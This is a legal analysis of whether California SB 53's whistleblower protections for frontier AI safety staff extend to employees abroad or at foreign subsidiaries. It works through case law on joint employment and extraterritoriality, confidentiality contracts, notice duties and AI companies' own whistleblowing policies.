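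SB 53's wording could be read to protect employees of a foreign subsidiary against the developer. Sarbanes-Oxley forbids discrimination against an employee "in the terms and conditions of employment", which suggests that the ban applies to the employer. SB 53 has no such phrase and refers only to a developer that "retaliates against a covered employee". A developer can retaliate against someone it doesn't employ, for example by cutting off their access to a model or removing them from a project. Tayo Daramola described this pattern in his complaint. He worked for Oracle Canada, and the supervisor he accused worked for Oracle America.

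The argument fails if the parent did not retaliate, as when the head of the London office dismisses the researcher without consulting the parent in San Francisco. The subsidiary itself has no duty under SB 53 unless it is also a developer. The D.C. Circuit cited a general rule that courts don't usually attribute a subsidiary's employment decisions to its parent.

If a manager holds posts in both companies, the parent can also argue that the manager ordered the dismissal on behalf of the subsidiary, even if the order came from San Francisco. A hospital group in California recently tried that defense.

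### Treating the parent as an employer

A researcher who cannot rely on the broad reading of "covered employee" can try to prove that the parent company was also their employer. California courts have developed several tests for this, for different kinds of claims.

The broadest comes from wage law. In the California Supreme Court's *Martinez v. Combs* (2010), seasonal farmworkers who picked strawberries for a grower named Isidro Munoz sought unpaid minimum wages from other businesses as well. Under the state's wage orders, the court held, to employ someone means any of the following:

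- to exercise control over the person's wages, hours or working conditions
- to suffer or permit the person to work
- to engage the person, which creates an ordinary employment relationship.

The pickers still lost because the merchants they sued had not hired or fired them and had no right to direct their work, according to *State Supreme Court Clarifies the Definition of Employ*, a commentary by the law firm Fisher Phillips. Munoz was insolvent, so the workers could not recover their wages from anyone else.

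A San Francisco parent might be quite different from those merchants. If its managers set the researcher's tasks, review the results and decide on promotions, it controls working conditions in an ordinary sense. In wage cases, this can be enough to make a parent liable. *Castaneda v. Ensign* (2014), covered in Seyfarth Shaw's guide for employers, *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024), established that a parent can be liable for the wage violations of a subsidiary it wholly owns. But these definitions belong to the wage orders, and SB 53 is not a wage order, so a judge might apply only the narrower, ordinary meaning of employment.

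#### The integrated-enterprise test

Discrimination law has a test that treats two companies as a single employer. Anne Laird sold advertising for the PennySaver, a publication owned by Sutton Industries, which was itself a subsidiary of the media company Capital Cities/ABC. After losing her job she sued the parent for sex discrimination, but not Sutton. In the California Court of Appeal's *Laird v. Capital Cities/ABC, Inc* (1998), the court borrowed a federal test with four factors:

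1. how far the companies' operations are interrelated
2. whether they have common management
3. whether one of them controls labor relations for both
4. whether they have common ownership or financial control.

Common ownership is never enough by itself. Courts often give the most weight to control of labor relations, and ask which company made the final decisions about the employee who is suing. The companies' operations must also overlap more than those of an ordinary parent and subsidiary, since every parent receives reports from its subsidiaries and benefits from their work.

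Laird had evidence that Sutton's managers told staff to use the Capital Cities name with customers, and that she could join the parent's stock option plan. The court found this insufficient because Sutton's own managers had fired her, and its president had approved the decision without telling anyone at the parent. The court said that an employee in her position has a "heavy burden", because courts strongly presume that a parent does not employ its subsidiary's staff.

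A London researcher with shares in the parent and an email address at the parent's domain would have little more evidence than Laird had. Evidence that a manager in San Francisco supervised the work and decided on the dismissal would matter far more, and would also help show where the retaliation happened.

Seyfarth Shaw's *Litigating California Wage & Hour Class and PAGA Actions* notes that courts use the four factors mainly in discrimination cases and less often in pay disputes. But in March 2026, a California appeals court applied them in a whistleblower case. Jared Stiver, a cardiac technologist at a hospital in Monterey, lost his job after reporting problems with billing and patient care, and sued the hospital and its parent, Montage Health. According to the law firm Buchalter's summary, *Stiver v. Community Hospital* (2026), the hospital and Montage Health shared senior executives and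 human resources staff, and people with roles at the parent reviewed or approved his suspension and dismissal.

Montage argued that its officers wore "subsidiary hats" rather than "parent hats" when they made decisions about Stiver. According to *Yes, But*, a report in the local newspaper Monterey County Now, the appeals judges were not persuaded and found evidence that control over his duties, suspension and termination ultimately "rested with Montage". But they upheld an order for a new trial on whether Montage was his employer, because nobody had instructed the jury on the legal test. The jury's $9.475 million award stood, but Montage's share of the liability depends on the new trial.

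*Stiver* is the closest of these cases to the London researcher's position, since it involves a whistleblower and a parent company that took part in the dismissal. But it has little value as authority because the opinion is unpublished, and California's court rules generally bar lawyers from citing such opinions as precedent. The hospital and its parent also operated in the same county, so the court did not have to consider a subsidiary in another country with its own employment law.

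The researcher would also need to state these facts in detail in the complaint. In September 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed claims against one of two related staffing companies that a worker said had jointly employed him during a six-week assignment. Buchalter's *Davidson-Gesser v. Aequor Healthcare Services, LLC* (2025) reports that the judge rejected the joint-employer and integrated-enterprise allegations before trial. That case was about wages, but an SB 53 claim in federal court would face the same early review.

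#### Alter ego and agency

In an alter-ego claim, the employee asks the court to disregard the legal separation between the companies. The employee must show that the companies' ownership and interests are so united that they no longer have separate personalities, and that treating them as separate would produce an unjust result. The court in *Laird* described this as more demanding than the integrated-enterprise test. Laird argued that losing her case would be unjust, and the court replied that she would lose because she had not sued her real employer.

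A related argument is that the subsidiary acted as the parent's agent. The parent must control the subsidiary so closely that it is merely the parent's instrument, and representing the parent to customers does not prove this. Most large AI companies probably keep separate accounts, contracts and boards for their foreign subsidiaries, so both arguments would usually fail. The researcher has a better chance using evidence about the dismissal itself than attacking the structure of the whole group.

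### What courts have done with staff abroad

In *Daramola v. Oracle America, Inc.*, the plaintiff alleged that Oracle America employed him because it owned Oracle Canada. The district judge considered that allegation wholly conclusory. He relied on what he called the "fundamental principle" that parents and subsidiaries are distinct entities, and found no facts in the complaint that would justify ignoring that separation.

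The earlier description of the companies' ownership was also wrong. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit's *Tayo Daramola v. Oracle America, Inc* (2024) described Oracle America and Oracle Canada as sister companies, both owned by Oracle Corporation. A researcher suing under SB 53 could also get the ownership wrong, with worse consequences. If a manager at one company gives the order, the researcher works for another, and a third trained the model, the manager's company may have no duty under section 1107.1.

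Airton Amorim De Almeida tried to avoid Daramola's difficulty by claiming that Western Digital, a computer storage maker based in San Jose, California, had hired him directly and employed him jointly with its Brazilian subsidiary. He lived in Brazil and was the company's finance director for Latin America. He had warned executives, and then the SEC, that a Brazilian contractor might be cheating the tax authorities. He lost his job after he fell for a phishing scam that cost the company about $2 million, and he alleged that people at the parent in the United States had made the decision.

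In the ruling reproduced in Tax Notes' *Former Employee's Suit Against Western Digital Corp. Is Dismissed* (2021), Judge Richard Seeborg dismissed the Brazilian subsidiary because a court in California had no jurisdiction over it. The subsidiary had no relevant contacts of its own with the state, and De Almeida could not rely on the parent's contacts without proving that the companies were alter egos. The judge followed *Ranza v. Nike* (2015), in which an employee of Nike's Dutch subsidiary had also failed to prove this. Under *Ranza*, a parent can take part directly in decisions about its subsidiary without becoming its alter ego, provided each company observes corporate formalities.

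The federal whistleblower claim against the parent failed too. The judge held that the warnings, the punishment and the harm all happened in Brazil, even if the parent made the decision in the United States. He also found the link between the warnings and the dismissal implausible, given the timing and the phishing scam. He did not decide whether Western Digital was a joint employer under California law. He declined to hear the state claims, which left De Almeida free to bring them in state court.

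More encouragingly, the D.C. Circuit wrote in Garvey's case that an overseas employee's relationship with an American parent might be "so intertwined" that applying Sarbanes-Oxley would count as domestic. It gave no example and declined to say more because Garvey's relationship did not fit that description. He advised on business in Asia, his internal clients were outside the United States, the staff who reported to him were in Asia, and nothing showed that anyone in the United States routinely supervised him.

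An AI safety researcher could have much closer ties to a parent company. Someone in London might test a San Francisco company's models every day, report to a manager at that company and have no British clients. But Daramola also had American supervisors, colleagues and customers, and the Ninth Circuit still placed his employment in Canada. The remark also concerns where a job is located under federal law, so it doesn't make a parent company an employer. In a California court, it would mainly support an argument that a judge should examine how the two companies worked together before dismissing the case because they are separate.

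### Three corporate structures

#### A California parent trains the model and a British subsidiary employs the safety team

Here the parent is the frontier developer and the subsidiary is not. The researcher should sue the parent and argue that it retaliated directly, with joint employment as a second argument. If the manager in San Francisco ordered the dismissal, the researcher has a reasonable case that the parent is responsible, and the order also supports the argument that the retaliation took place in California. If managers in London acted alone, the researcher probably has no claim, because the parent took no part in the dismissal and section 1107.1 does not bind the subsidiary.

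A parent could go further and have the subsidiary's managers sign off on every dismissal. As in Stiver's case, evidence of who actually made the decision would matter more than the signature.

#### The British subsidiary begins the training

If the subsidiary starts a training run above the threshold and uses the computing power itself, it is both the employer and a frontier developer, so the researcher no longer has to prove anything about the parent. Under the revenue test, the parent's income would probably also make the subsidiary a large frontier developer, subject to all the extra duties.

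The difficulty is then whether the court has power over the subsidiary. A British company with no California contacts of its own could ask to be dismissed from the case, as Western Digital's Brazilian subsidiary did. Training a model on servers in California might not be enough to keep the company in the case. Earlier in Daramola's case, the judge held that using Oracle's California servers did not give people elsewhere systematic contacts with the state. The researcher would have a stronger argument if the subsidiary filed safety reports with California's Office of Emergency Services and then punished the researcher for telling the state's Attorney General that they were false, because those contacts would bear directly on the claim.

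The parent might also avoid liability under section 1107.1. If a manager in San Francisco orders the dismissal but the parent has trained no model above the threshold, the parent is not a frontier developer and the section does not forbid the manager's order. The researcher would have to show that the parent took part in the training, perhaps by ordering the run and supplying the computing power, so that both companies "initiated" it. Otherwise the researcher would have to bring a claim against the parent under section 1102.5, which binds employers and their agents in every industry but is also difficult to apply to jobs abroad.

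#### A foreign developer has no staff in California

If a French company trains a large model and employs its own researchers in Paris, they work directly for the developer, not for a subsidiary. But SB 53 would protect a researcher dismissed there only if the law applies worldwide, and a California court might not have jurisdiction over the company.

Opening a small sales subsidiary in San Francisco would not change much for the researcher. Under *Ranza*, a court does not attribute one company's contacts with California to another just because they belong to the same group. The company would have some contact with the state through its own sales to Californians, but a dismissal in Paris has little to do with those sales. The position would change if the company moved the people who run its safety program to California, because a manager there could then order the dismissal on behalf of the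 company that trained the model.

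## Staff whom the developer itself employs at foreign sites

Some safety staff abroad may work directly for the California company that trained the model. They don't have to prove that the developer is their employer, so the only dispute is whether SB 53 reaches them abroad. Their chances of protection depend partly on how they came to be there. The table applies the three views of SB 53's reach to four arrangements for a researcher who is a covered employee on the San Francisco company's own payroll.

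| Arrangement | The employee must work in California | A decision in California is enough | SB 53 protects safety staff everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-week trip from San Francisco | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| Posting of several months to a foreign training site | Unclear; depends on the period a court counts | Protected if managers decided in California; otherwise unclear | Protected |
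| Permanent remote work from another country | Not protected | Protected if managers decided in California | Protected |
| Work split among countries | Protected if California is the base and no other country has most of the work | Protected on the same condition, or if managers decided in California | Protected |

The last column never changes because that view ignores geography. No court has adopted it. Everyone protected in the first column is also protected in the middle one. In *Saberin*, the arrest-record case, a decision made in California was a second way to qualify for protection, so a researcher who still counts as a California worker should not need to show where the company made its decision. If the head of a Norwegian site dismissed a San Francisco researcher who was visiting for two weeks, the researcher would have a claim under either of the first two views.

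The arrangement matters most in the first column. Courts have decided a few cases about people who worked overseas, all of them over pay.

### A pilot trainer, two tour leaders and a caregiver

John Sarviss, a California resident, took a job in 2007 with the military contractor General Dynamics Information Technology. He trained for a week in North Carolina and a week in Texas, waited at home in California for two weeks, and then spent about 90 days in Pakistan teaching pilots to fly with night-vision goggles. He sometimes worked more than 70 hours a week, and sued for overtime and missed breaks.

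In *Sarviss v. General Dynamics Information Technology, Inc.*, Pregerson (2009) held that California's wage orders did not apply to Sarviss because he did not work principally in California. Although Sarviss lived in the state, he had spent 80% to 90% of his roughly 16 working weeks elsewhere.

The judge called the law unclear and relied on the presumption against applying it abroad. He was also not convinced that the policy of reading wage laws broadly affects where they apply. A company could cite that view to argue that SB 53's instruction to construe the act liberally does not extend it abroad. The judge also wanted to avoid a possible conflict with the constitutional limits on regulating commerce elsewhere, but that reason is weaker now because the US Supreme Court read those limits more narrowly in the 2023 pork case.

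One of Sarviss's claims survived because it concerned purchases he made in California. He wanted the company to reimburse him for supplies he bought while waiting to leave, and the judge would not dismiss the claim because the two sides disagreed about whether the company had directed him to buy them.

The next case involved Adventures Rolling Cross-Country, a California company with its office in Mill Valley that runs trips for teenagers. Peter Wright and Michelle Trame, who led trips abroad, claimed minimum wages and overtime, saying they had been on call 24 hours a day. *'Teen tour' chaperones file suit over wages* (Sumers, 2012) reported that they said they had signed contracts stating they would follow California law while abroad. *Judge Limits Extraterritorial Reach Of Calif. Wage Laws* (Sundar, 2012) valued the proposed class action at $6 million.

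In May 2012 Judge Edward Chen dismissed the claims for work done overseas. He called the place of work "the most important factor", ahead of where employees live or receive their pay, according to Mondaq's *Clarifying the Presumption Against Extraterritoriality*, which was written by the company's lawyers. He also found it "doubly telling" that the Legislature had extended other parts of the Labor Code beyond the state but not the sections on minimum wages and overtime.

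The claims for work in California continued. According to a later order in *Wright v. Adventures Rolling Cross Country, Inc.*, issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in April 2013, trip leaders spent about 10 to 14 days in Mill Valley on training before the trip and debriefing afterward. Wright's trip lasted 23 days and Trame's 25, so if each led only that trip, California accounted for between 29% and 38% of the job. The judge also held that if a leader worked in California for part of a week, the whole week counted, though the company had not contested the point.

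That solution works for wages because a court can apply California law to some weeks and not others. A court can't divide a dismissal that way, so in an SB 53 case it would have to decide whether California law covers the job as a whole.

A short overseas assignment can also fall outside the Labor Code if it is not part of a California job. Maissaa Mousa spent three and a half weeks in Beirut in 2012 as a caregiver for the president of International Patients Network. A letter to the French consulate had said she would work in the Los Angeles office after the trip, but she resigned the day she returned to the United States. Lawzilla's *International Patients Network, Inc. v. Maissaa Mousa* (2018) reproduces a California trial judge's tentative ruling against her wage claims. The judge found that she had done no work for the company in California, and did not count the time she spent there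 getting a visa and being interviewed. A trial court's tentative ruling does not bind other courts, but its reasoning closely follows *Sarviss*.

In all three rulings, the employer had hired someone for a job that was mainly overseas or began there. None of them covers an established San Francisco researcher whom an AI company sends abroad for half a year. The rulings also concern pay, which an employee earns by working in a particular place.

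### Counting the days

The test in *Ward*, the case about United's flight crews, is more exact. An employee must do most of their work in California or, if they don't do most of it in any one state, do some of it in California and be based there. Kruger wrote the test for wage statements and for people who move between American states, so a court could reject the analogy to a whistleblower who works in several countries.

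#### A posting of 150 days

Suppose the company sends a researcher to a training site in Norway for 150 of the 220 days they work in a year, and they spend the other 70 in San Francisco. Norway then accounts for 68% of the work, so it is the researcher's principal place of work that year. A permanent desk in San Francisco does not change this, because the researcher's base matters only when no single place has a majority of the work.

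The result depends on measuring work over a single year, and nothing in SB 53 supports choosing a year. In *Ward* the court used the pay period, usually about two weeks. If a court did the same here, even a researcher on a two-week trip would be working entirely abroad for the period, losing protection on departure and regaining it on return. The Legislature is unlikely to have wanted a ban on retaliation to work that way.

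A court could also consider the whole period of employment, as the judge did in *Sarviss*. This hurt Sarviss because his job lasted only four months, but it would help a researcher who had spent five years in San Francisco before the posting. Only 150 of the researcher's 1,320 working days over six years, or 11%, would have been in Norway, so California would clearly be the principal place of work.

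For a temporary posting, it seems better to consider the whole employment, because the company is taking away a San Francisco job that the researcher expected to return to. In the federal cases, the US Labor Department's review board looked to the employee's "permanent or principal" worksite, which would also favor someone on a fixed-term posting. This argument is weaker if the company keeps extending the posting or fills the San Francisco job.

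A developer may post an employee abroad as retaliation. If a researcher in San Francisco warns of a catastrophic risk and the company responds by transferring them to a foreign site, it has retaliated against someone who was working in California. The researcher's claim should succeed on any of the three views if they can prove the motive. It would be less clear whether the law covers a later dismissal at the foreign site, but a judge would probably be reluctant to let the company rely on an unlawful transfer.

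#### Work in three countries

Suppose the researcher spends 90 days in Britain, 70 in Norway and 60 in San Francisco. These are 41%, 32% and 27% of the total, so no place has a majority and the second part of the test applies. A flight attendant's base is their home airport, and the researcher's would probably be the office from which the company sends them to the other sites. If that office is in San Francisco, the researcher meets the test, even though they spend the fewest days in California.

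Small changes in the calendar can reverse the result:

- If the researcher spends the last 60 days in Japan instead of San Francisco, the test fails, because it requires at least some work in California.
- If the company moves 21 days from Norway to Britain, Britain has 111 of the 220 days. That is a majority, and the base in San Francisco no longer counts.
- If the researcher normally reports to the London office and only visits San Francisco, the base is London, wherever the manager sits.

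The court did not decide what happens to someone who has no base at all, such as a researcher who works from hotels.

A sharp line like this works well for payroll departments, which need to know in advance which form to use, but less well for a whistleblower law, because the employer usually controls the travel schedule. Kruger also objected to a broader test partly because of a practical burden that a ban on retaliation does not create. Section 226 requires employers to keep copies of wage statements at the place of employment or at a central location in California. Under a test based on residence, a business operating only in Nevada might have to open a records office in California for one employee who chose to live there.

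The researcher could try a more literal argument, that a foreign country is not a "state" in the sense of *Ward*. Someone who worked 150 days in Norway would then not have done most of their work in any one state, and could rely on their base in San Francisco. This argument would probably fail, because the court wanted to avoid conflicts with other sovereigns, and Norway is one.

Courts in other states have applied state employment laws to people who travel for work. Kruger cited *Dow v. Casale* (2013), in which a Massachusetts court applied the state's wage law to a Massachusetts company's salesperson who lived in Florida and sold in more than 19 states. She also cited *Bostain v. Food Express* (2007), in which Washington's overtime law covered the hours a Washington-based truck driver worked outside the state. Neither case concerned work in other countries, but both support coverage for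 a researcher who is based in California and travels.

### Permanent remote work

The London researcher belongs in this group if the San Francisco company employs them directly. If SB 53 protects only employees who work in California, the researcher has almost no argument for coverage. Ten days a year at headquarters would be less than 5% of the work, and Anthony Hill's week in California did not save his claim against Workday.

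Even Aceves (2024), a lawyer for employees, accepted in *Golden State boundaries* that, as a rule of thumb, California law does not apply to people who have never worked in the state or who do so only irregularly. She also read *Sullivan*, the case of the Oracle instructors, to mean that the place of work matters and the location of the decision-makers does not. She wrote before *Saberin*, which concerned an employee on a California company's own payroll in another state. That case is therefore closer to this researcher's position than any case about a subsidiary.

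Part of the reasoning in *Daramola*, the case of the Oracle project manager in Montreal, would also not apply to a researcher whom the San Francisco company hired directly under a California contract. Of the foreign connections on which the Ninth Circuit relied, the researcher would share only the home abroad. The court did not say whether living and working abroad would have been enough on its own to defeat the claims. Judging by *Hill*, it usually is under the Labor Code, so the researcher's best chance is still to prove that someone in California decided on the retaliation.

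### Who works at a foreign training site

A frontier developer might train a model in its own data center abroad or rent space in someone else's, and SB 53 does not require it to publish which. According to the copy of the act in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025), a transparency report must contain information including the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but need not include where the company trained the model or who staffed the site. The public therefore depends largely on what companies choose to announce.

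A developer can also train a model abroad while its safety staff stay in the United States, because researchers can start a training run, watch it and test the resulting model over a network from San Francisco. The people who have to be on site are mostly those who keep the data center running, such as electricians, cooling engineers, guards and the technicians who replace failed servers.

Most of these workers would not be covered employees even if the data center were in California. Keeping servers cool does not count as managing the risk of critical safety incidents, even though the model depends on it. Many may also work for the building's owner or a maintenance firm, and SB 53 does not cover contractors.

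A few jobs at the site could qualify. A large frontier developer's published framework must describe how it protects unreleased model weights from theft and tampering, and how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. An employee who carries out those parts of the framework, for example by controlling access to the machines that hold the weights, has a reasonable claim to be managing the risk of such incidents. So does an engineer whose duties include shutting down the machines if a model escapes the company's control. A gate guard's job includes stopping thieves, but the guard has a much weaker claim because theft of the weights counts as a critical safety incident only if serious consequences follow.

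An electrician who learns that managers have disconnected the equipment that monitors a model would therefore have no claim under section 1107.1, in California or in Norway. In California, the electrician could use section 1102.5, the general whistleblower statute, if they had reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking a law. In Norway, the electrician would first have to show that section 1102.5 applies there. Daramola failed to show that it applied in Canada.

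## Confidentiality contracts, notices and reporting channels for staff abroad

Besides banning retaliation, SB 53 limits the contracts that frontier developers may use, requires them to tell covered employees about their rights, and requires large frontier developers to run an anonymous reporting channel. These duties may not all apply equally to staff abroad. Under *Ward*, a court must ask which connections to California matter for a particular law, and the answer may differ between a contract written in San Francisco and a poster in a London office.

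A company would object that all these duties are in one section and benefit the same covered employees. In *Oman*, the California Supreme Court applied one test to two wage laws because they work together. A judge could likewise adopt one rule about where covered employees must work and apply it to all of section 1107.1. The researcher can reply that the definition of a covered employee refers to a person's job, not where they work, so any geographical limit has to come from the individual duties.

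### Contracts that block a report

Section 1107.1(a) forbids a developer to "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" a rule, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected disclosure. A company can do these things in different places. Suppose its lawyers in San Francisco write a confidentiality agreement that requires staff worldwide to get the company's permission before contacting any government. The company makes and adopts the agreement in California. A researcher signs it in London, and the company might later enforce it with a letter from San Francisco or a lawsuit in England.

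Writing a confidentiality restriction in California is the clearest case of in-state conduct under SB 53's whistleblower rules, because the writing can be a violation in itself, unlike Oracle's adoption of a mistaken overtime policy in *Sullivan*.

The company's answer is that a contract does harm only where it binds someone, and the researcher's contract binds no one in California. The ban covers agreements that prevent a covered employee from reporting. If only people who work in California are covered employees, the London contract restrains none of them, no matter who drafted it. It may also be hard to say where a contract was drafted. A New York law firm might write the template, London lawyers might adapt it, and a personnel office in Dublin might send it out. Kruger objected to that kind of uncertainty in *Ward*.

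A single worldwide agreement weakens the company's answer, because it also binds the safety staff in San Francisco. The company has then broken section 1107.1 whether or not SB 53 covers staff in London. A San Francisco researcher could seek an injunction, and if the judge barred the company from using the clause at all, colleagues abroad would benefit without having to prove that SB 53 covers them. The company would ask for an order limited to its California staff, and a cautious judge might agree. If the London office drafts a separate agreement for its staff, researchers there lose both this route and the argument based on the company's conduct in California.

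Section 1107.1(b) adds a narrower rule, which bars a developer from signing a contract that would stop a covered employee from making a disclosure that section 1102.5, the general whistleblower statute, protects. According to the California Legislature's summary, section 1102.5 already barred restrictive rules, regulations and policies, but the summary does not mention contracts. The new rule does not include the word "enforce", so it seems not to affect contracts that a company signed before 2026. It also covers only disclosures that section 1102.5 protects, and the Ninth Circuit held that section 1102.5 did not protect Tayo Daramola in Montreal. If it does not protect the researcher's reports from London either, the company can argue that the contract blocks no protected disclosure.

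Neither rule helps staff who are not covered employees. Luskin criticizes the act for this because restrictive agreements are documented across the industry. Section 1107.1(a) also does not stop a company from forbidding the London researcher to contact a British regulator, because foreign regulators are not among the protected recipients.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In the AI industry's best-known dispute over such contracts, Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI barred former employees from ever criticizing it, and that those who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems*. After protests, OpenAI said it would release past employees from the agreements. The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on 'serious risks' of AI* reported that Jacob Hilton, a former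 employee, gave the company credit for the change but said staff might still fear being fired and sued.

That July, whistleblowers complained in a letter to the US Securities and Exchange Commission about the company's employment, nondisclosure and severance agreements. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers* reports their argument that the agreements could have penalized workers for raising concerns with federal regulators and made them waive their right to federal whistleblower rewards. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to bar such reports and published its whistleblowing policy a few months later.

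SB 53 would not have stopped the ban on criticism itself, because the act does not protect public statements. It would now forbid a term that kept a covered employee from warning a federal authority about a catastrophic risk. Exit agreements raise another problem because the act defines a covered employee as "an employee" with certain responsibilities. A person who signs on the last day of work still fits that definition, but a company could argue that a former employee it threatens a year later does not.

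For a researcher leaving the London office, their equity may be the strongest link to California. Even if a British subsidiary pays their salary, the shares are usually in the parent company, so people in San Francisco would probably decide whether to cancel them. That decision would be an act by the developer itself, in California, and the researcher would not have to prove that the parent was also their employer.

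OpenAI's contracts now seem less restrictive. In answers published in *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), part of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's comparison of AI companies, OpenAI said its confidentiality clauses could limit some public disclosures but exempt reports made internally or to regulators. It also said it used non-disparagement clauses only where a current or former employee had entered a mutual agreement with the company.

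### Notices and remote staff

Under section 1107.1(d), a developer must give all covered employees clear notice of their rights, and the act offers two ways to do it:

- The developer keeps a notice posted in "any workplace maintained by the frontier developer", gives new covered employees an equivalent notice, and periodically sends one to those who work remotely.
- At least once a year, the developer sends every covered employee a written notice and makes sure that each of them acknowledges it.

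Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* describes both as compulsory, but the act requires only "either".

An employee abroad can build an argument on the clause about remote staff. Legislators knew that some covered employees would work off the developer's premises and gave them the same notice as everyone else. They set no limit on how far away those employees could be, so the wording fits a researcher working from home in Lisbon as well as one in Fresno.

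The argument is weaker than it seems because the clause solves a practical problem for people whom the act already covers, which is that remote employees can't see a poster in the office. The word "any" before "workplace" doesn't settle the matter either. The overtime law in *Sullivan* covered "any work" and "any employee", but the instructors relied on those words to claim overtime for work they did inside California.

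The duty to give notice may have the narrowest geographic reach. Like the wage statements in *Ward*, the notice is a document that employers must supply so that employees can check or use their rights. For wage statements, the court looked at where the employee worked, not where the employer prepared the document. A poster would also have to hang in a British office, and if a subsidiary leases that office, the developer may not "maintain" it. The yearly written notice avoids this last problem because it goes directly to employees.

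A missing notice would rarely be worth suing over, but it matters in practice. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in the industry, interviewed current and former insiders at frontier AI companies. AIWI's *AI Companies* reports that a large share of them did not know or understand their company's whistleblowing system.

Sending the notice to everyone could also mislead the London researcher about rights that a court later denies. A judge is unlikely to apply the statute abroad just because a company sent the notice there. But the notice would be useful evidence that the company thought the researcher's job fit the definition of a covered employee.

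### The anonymous channel

Section 1107.1(e) applies only to large frontier developers. They must provide a "reasonable internal process" through which a covered employee can report anonymously, and must send that employee a monthly update on the investigation and the company's response. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and responses with the company's officers and directors, except any officer or director accused in the report.

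There is a stronger case for applying this duty abroad than for applying the notice requirement there. The developer does much of the required work at headquarters, where staff can run the system and prepare the reports for directors. The duty's purpose also covers foreign offices, since directors need to know about a failed safety test whether it happens in London or San Francisco. Letting a British employee submit a report interferes with British employment law much less than ordering the company to reinstate that employee would. But the act does not define "reasonable," so a company could still argue that a reasonable process need not serve every country.

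Access to the channel would not by itself protect the researcher from punishment. The Institute for Law & AI points out that an employee needs only good faith to use the channel but is protected from retaliation only with reasonable cause to believe the report. Protection may also depend on who receives the report. A compliance officer who reads anonymous reports might be neither the researcher's superior nor a covered employee, and would then be a protected recipient only if handling warnings about catastrophic risk makes that officer responsible for addressing the risk. The better reading is that handling the warnings does create that responsibility, because otherwise the act would require a channel without protecting the people who use it.

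The Institute also warns that companies can probably work out who sent a report, and that the act doesn't explicitly forbid them to try. The risk is greater in a small foreign office, such as one in London where only five people ran the test that a report describes.

### What the companies' own policies cover

OpenAI's published policy addresses staff abroad most directly. The January 12 version (OpenAI, 2026) defines the company as "OpenAI and its subsidiaries" and applies to employees, agents, interns and outside workers who provide services to it. An appendix adds terms for the European Union, India, Ireland, Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The United Kingdom has no entry, so a researcher in London would rely on the general terms. Those terms allow anyone to report to an outside authority, including any national agency that enforces laws, without telling OpenAI first. OpenAI gives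 California's hotline as an example for reporting breaches of SB 53 and potentially catastrophic safety issues, and does not reserve it for staff in California.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive from any frontier AI company. It also found that the policy omitted several of SB 53's requirements, including monthly updates, quarterly reports to directors and the notice of employees' rights. OpenAI may meet these requirements in practice. AIWI approved of the anonymous channel being open to all employees, not just those with safety duties.

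Other companies have published less:

- Anthropic published a policy in December 2025 on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main set of safety commitments. AIWI explains that this is not a complete whistleblowing policy, and that Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies it had not made public. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes three internal channels for its employees, one of them anonymous.
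- Google DeepMind had no public whistleblowing policy of its own in November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). Google's code of conduct has a no-retaliation clause that covers employees and its extended workforce.
- Meta's code of conduct refers to a separate whistleblower policy, which the Institute could not find in public.
- xAI kept its policy private but said that employees could warn government agencies of imminent threats to public safety.
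- DeepSeek and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, had no public policy that the Institute could find. Alibaba's code of ethics mentions internal whistleblowing rules.

The companies' answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey do not establish what protections staff abroad have. Under the survey's instructions, reproduced in *FLI Index 2025 Winter Anthropic* (2025), companies with different policies for different regions had to answer for the policy that covered most of their frontier AI staff. A company could therefore truthfully report strong protections even if its London office had weaker ones.

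### What a worldwide promise is worth

On paper, a policy like OpenAI's gives the London researcher more protection than SB 53 does. A good-faith concern that a model could harm someone is enough, and the researcher does not have to prove that the parent is the employer, that the job involves critical safety incidents or that more than 50 people could die. The policy also protects reports to a British agency. A researcher who complains of retaliation can ask the company to discipline the manager responsible.

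OpenAI's policy may not give the researcher a right that a court will enforce. AIWI explains that internal policies create such rights only if they say so explicitly and the employment contract does not disclaim them. It found no such binding language in OpenAI's policy. American technology companies usually employ people "at will", meaning that either side can end the job at any time. A contract in London may work differently, so the policy's legal force there would depend on the contract and on British law.

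Unlike SB 53, the policy also can't shift the burden of proof to the company, make the company pay the researcher's legal fees or authorize a judge to order an injunction. OpenAI's definition of retaliation excludes "honest feedback or performance management", which gives a manager who lowers a researcher's rating an easy defense. The company can also revise the policy, as it did in January.

A developer could voluntarily write the protections of section 1107.1 into its contracts with staff abroad. A researcher in London could then sue for breach of contract without showing that SB 53 applies there.

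A promise can also gain legal force if a large frontier developer includes it in the safety framework it publishes under SB 53. The developer must comply with that framework, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty if it does not. If the framework includes a promise not to punish any employee, anywhere in the world, who reports a breach of it, then dismissing the London researcher for such a report could violate the framework. The researcher could not bring that case or collect the penalty. But the Attorney General would only have to show that the company broke its published commitment, not that the researcher was a covered employee. A company can avoid the risk by leaving the promise out of its framework or limiting it to staff in the United States.

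## What protects staff abroad if SB 53 does not

If SB 53 doesn't cover the London researcher, the employment contract or British law could still protect them, and a federal statute might one day. The contract is the easiest of these to change because only the company has to agree, but a standard clause choosing California law protects employees less than they might expect.

### What a California contract clause does

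Pejman Saberin, the engineer in Utah whom Alation fired after his arrest, had signed an offer letter that didn't name a governing law. He had also signed a separate agreement on inventions and confidential information, which chose California law and sent employment disputes to arbitration "pursuant to California law". Saberin argued that this clause gave him the protection of the state's arrest-record statutes.

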